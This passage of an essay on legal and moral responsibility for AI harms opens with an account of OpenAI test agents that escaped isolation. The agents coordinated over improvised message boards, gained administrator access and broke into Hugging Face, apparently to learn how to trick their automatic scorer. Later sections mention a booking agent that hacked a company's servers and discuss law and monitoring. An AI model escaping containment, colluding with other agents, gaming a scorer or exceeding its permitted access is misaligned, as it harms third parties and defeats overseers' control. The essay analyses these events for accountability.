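In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran on general-purpose language models, so they were not specialised in the usual sense, but each had the narrow task of breaking into a practice program and retrieving a hidden piece of data.

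According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an oversight. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

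Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do this. But people there made a series of decisions in the weeks before, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report describe:

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. | Training and testing continued. |
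| 27 June | An alert led on-call staff to agents that were using a message board and probing the internal network during a hacking test. | The staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| 5 to 7 July | Agents had disabled a shared service and gained administrator access to it. | Staff closed the weaknesses they knew of, and the tests resumed. |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led investigators to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier. | OpenAI stopped the tests. |

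OpenAI could make Matthias's argument that nobody could have predicted what these agents would do. The agents exploited software weaknesses that the software's makers did not know about, and OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of its kind. This may be a good excuse for the first incident in May. But by the end of that month, a team at OpenAI knew that agents could reach the internet when they were not supposed to. It was foreseeable that agents trained to break into computers might break into somebody else's, even if nobody could have foreseen that they would choose Hugging Face.

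It is harder to say who lost the excuse. On-call staff had come across a message board used by the agents on 27 June, but they may not have had the authority to stop all the tests. The leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July had that authority, but did not realise that the agents had been using a message board or why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it passed on and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident. Pettit would say that the company itself was at fault for this. But managers designed the reporting rules, and it would also be fair to ask them why a team that saw agents escaping did not have to tell anyone who could stop the agents.

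OpenAI has a partial justification. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, and a company that never measures this may release something dangerous. This justifies removing filters that would have stopped the agents from attempting their tasks, but not leaving the agents unmonitored. OpenAI already had programs that monitor agents' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It later found that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That version may have benefited from hindsight, but OpenAI now requires such monitoring when it tests its most capable models, so it evidently thinks it can monitor agents and still measure what they can do.

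METR found that some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined in anyway, while others refused, which may tempt some people to blame the agents. But the agents' behaviour depends heavily on choices their developer makes. When OpenAI later gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that its public products use, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall by more than a factor of 100. Champagne's argument that nobody can answer for a truly autonomous agent therefore does not fit these agents.

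Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI's investigation of itself. METR's investigators had access to more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions, but they did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings or check OpenAI's report. So no independent body has yet established why the on-call staff let the June test continue or what they knew at the time.

A public interest group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. California's attorney general also sued in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and implies that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI says its own alert led it to the connection.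 No court has ruled on these allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

OpenAI told CBS News that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it is a risky defence against the charge of carelessness, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every laboratory knows about.

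The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to answer for what happened. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI can point to its long public report and the access it gave METR. But a company chooses which questions to answer in its own report, and being answerable means leaving that choice to the people entitled to ask. So far the consequences for OpenAI have been some delayed research and a good deal of embarrassment, and Hugging Face has had to repair its systems.

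### Refusing to let defendants blame the AI

Lawmakers can spare victims some of this work by settling in advance who has to answer for the harm. At a minimum, they can stop defendants from blaming the software. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia did this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal person, rejected the argument, and awarded Moffatt about C$800, including interest and fees.

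The tribunal found against Air Canada because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It did not need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada did not explain it. By the same reasoning, a hospital that tells a patient her scan is clear makes that statement itself, whichever program it used. But an airline can easily check a chatbot's answer against its own refund policy, while a hospital has no list of right answers for future scans. A hospital that had tested and monitored its system properly would have taken reasonable care, so a patient who relied on *Moffatt* would probably lose.

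California has put a similar idea into statute. AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. The claimant must still prove everything the claim would require without AI, so a victim cannot recover damages for negligence if everyone took reasonable care.

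### Liability without fault

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes even if the manufacturer was not careless. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so it will be some time before courts interpret it.

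Victims must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This would help patients, who cannot interpret a neural network's weights.

Even so, the directive might not help the 40. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The developer would argue that the screening system is not defective, because it misses fewer cancers than doctors do and she had told the hospital its miss rate. One of the 40 would argue that she was entitled to expect the program to find a tumour that any competent doctor would have seen. The directive does not settle which comparison counts. In his philosophical case for strict liability, List assumes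 that somebody would pay for whatever harm an autonomous system does. The directive requires compensation only when the product was defective, and a system can harm people without being defective.

The skin cream example shows that the directive can also be stricter than morality. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, though member states may remove this defence in some cases. The defence does not apply merely because reasonable tests would have missed the defect. If somebody could in principle have discovered that the cream hides tumours, the developer may have to pay even though blaming her would be unfair.

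The hospital is not the manufacturer, so the directive does not cover its decision to do without second readings. A patient who wants to challenge that decision has to use ordinary medical negligence law, even though the decision may matter more to her than anything the developer did.

### Naming a responsible company

The United Kingdom has decided in advance who is responsible when a car drives itself. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is in control, but she must take over when the system signals her to, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The company can lose its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it withholds safety information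 or gives false information. The government planned to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

The Act would not have protected Vasquez. A vehicle counts as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor it in order to intervene at once, and her job was to do that. This requirement is also one of the Act's best features, because it means a company cannot sell a car as self-driving, require the driver to watch for mistakes, and then blame the driver for missing one.

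The drawback of this rule is that some passengers will see a danger the car has missed, and the Act gives them no legal reason to act on it unless the car prompts them to. Parliament presumably thought it better for one party to have a clear duty than for two to rely on each other. Naumov and Tao's theorems support this to some extent, since a procedure in which several people can each prevent an outcome tends to diffuse responsibility. A hospital could do the same by specifying in its contract with the developer which of them must look for missed cancers.

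### Criminal liability for developers and operators

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the bill's two main rules. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.

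The rule for developers requires fault, so it would not punish people just for being in charge. But it seems to require only ordinary negligence, which Danaher thinks is too little to justify punishment. Murphy wants the heads of large AI companies to face prison. A chief executive who was told about escaping agents and did nothing might deserve prison. One whose staff never told her seems more like General Yamashita, unless she had arranged not to be told.

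The rule for operators is stranger, at least in MeriTalk's summary, because it seems to depend on whether the agent was reckless. Alice's booking agent wrote that breaking into the storage company's servers was a serious step and then did it, which sounds reckless. Alice knowingly ran the agent, so if courts read the rule this way, the agent's supposed state of mind could make her guilty of a crime she had tried to prevent. A court could avoid this by requiring that the operator herself be reckless.

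The bill had not become law by 9 November 2026, when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) discussed what would happen if it passed. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will have to be reintroduced. The Democrats won both houses in November, and voters cared about AI, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form Congress's efforts will take. In any case, a new criminal law could not apply to what OpenAI did in July.

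### Moving responsibility by contract

Senators are trying to place liability on developers, but some developers are trying to pass it on to their customers. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" when its AI makes a mistake.

There can be good reasons for a contract term that makes the hospital pay for the system's errors. The hospital knows its patients and scanners, and the developer cannot check how every customer uses the system. A hospital that has to pay for errors will also test more carefully before it buys. But it cannot correct the training data or retrain the program, and it may not be allowed to inspect either. When an error comes from the data or the training, the hospital pays for something only the developer could have prevented, and the developer has less reason to prevent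 it.

Contracts also bind only the people who agree to them. The 40 patients never accepted the developer's terms, and the EU directive bars manufacturers from excluding their liability to victims by contract. The term settles who pays between the two companies, but it does not affect who was careless. If the developer hid that the system fails on older scanners, she is to blame for the resulting harm even if the hospital has agreed to cover every claim.

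### Whether liability closes a moral gap

Suppose the law makes the developer of a cancer-detection system pay whenever it misses a cancer that a doctor would have caught, even if the developer took all reasonable care. Some would say this closes the responsibility gap, while others would say it compensates the victims but leaves the gap open.

Making the developer pay even when nobody was careless arguably closes the gap. If I borrow your bicycle and somebody steals it through no fault of mine, I still owe you a bicycle. Few people would call that debt a legal fiction or a poor substitute for blame. I had the benefit of the bicycle, so it is fair that I bear the loss. The developer likewise profits from a system that she knows will fail some patients, and she can raise her price to cover their claims. A law that makes her pay turns a vague sense that she owes them something into a definite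 duty. When nobody was careless, it is hard to see what more is called for than repair by the party who chose to take the risk and an explanation of what went wrong. If so, there is no gap on the mismatch definition.

Critics of strict liability can point out that the developer pays the same whether or not she was careless. Nobody has to find out if she was, because the patient wins either way. The patient therefore cannot learn from the payment whether somebody wronged her or she was unlucky, and many people care about this more than about money. An insurer will probably pay, and the developer may treat the premium as one more business expense. A settlement can also leave the question of blame unanswered. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter long before the NTSB had established what the company did wrong, and the settlement ended their claim without any court deciding whether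 Uber was to blame.

Each argument is right about a different kind of case. If nobody was at fault, no blame has gone unassigned, and a fair rule about who pays can give the patient nearly everything she is entitled to. The rule should also require somebody to explain the error, because an insurer can pay her without anyone doing so. A person who was at fault is still to blame after the patient is paid, and the payment may help to hide that. Strict liability therefore works best alongside an investigation that, like the NTSB's, does not depend on the victim going to court.

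Laws and rules can also change who will be at fault next time, which the bicycle example leaves out. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule for the most severe alerts from its monitoring programs. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the people on call had to judge for themselves whether to stop the test, and it is still unclear how much they are to blame for letting it run. If such an alert comes again and the person on call ignores it, she will have neglected a definite duty. If OpenAI has not given her the power to stop the test, its managers will have neglected a definite duty.
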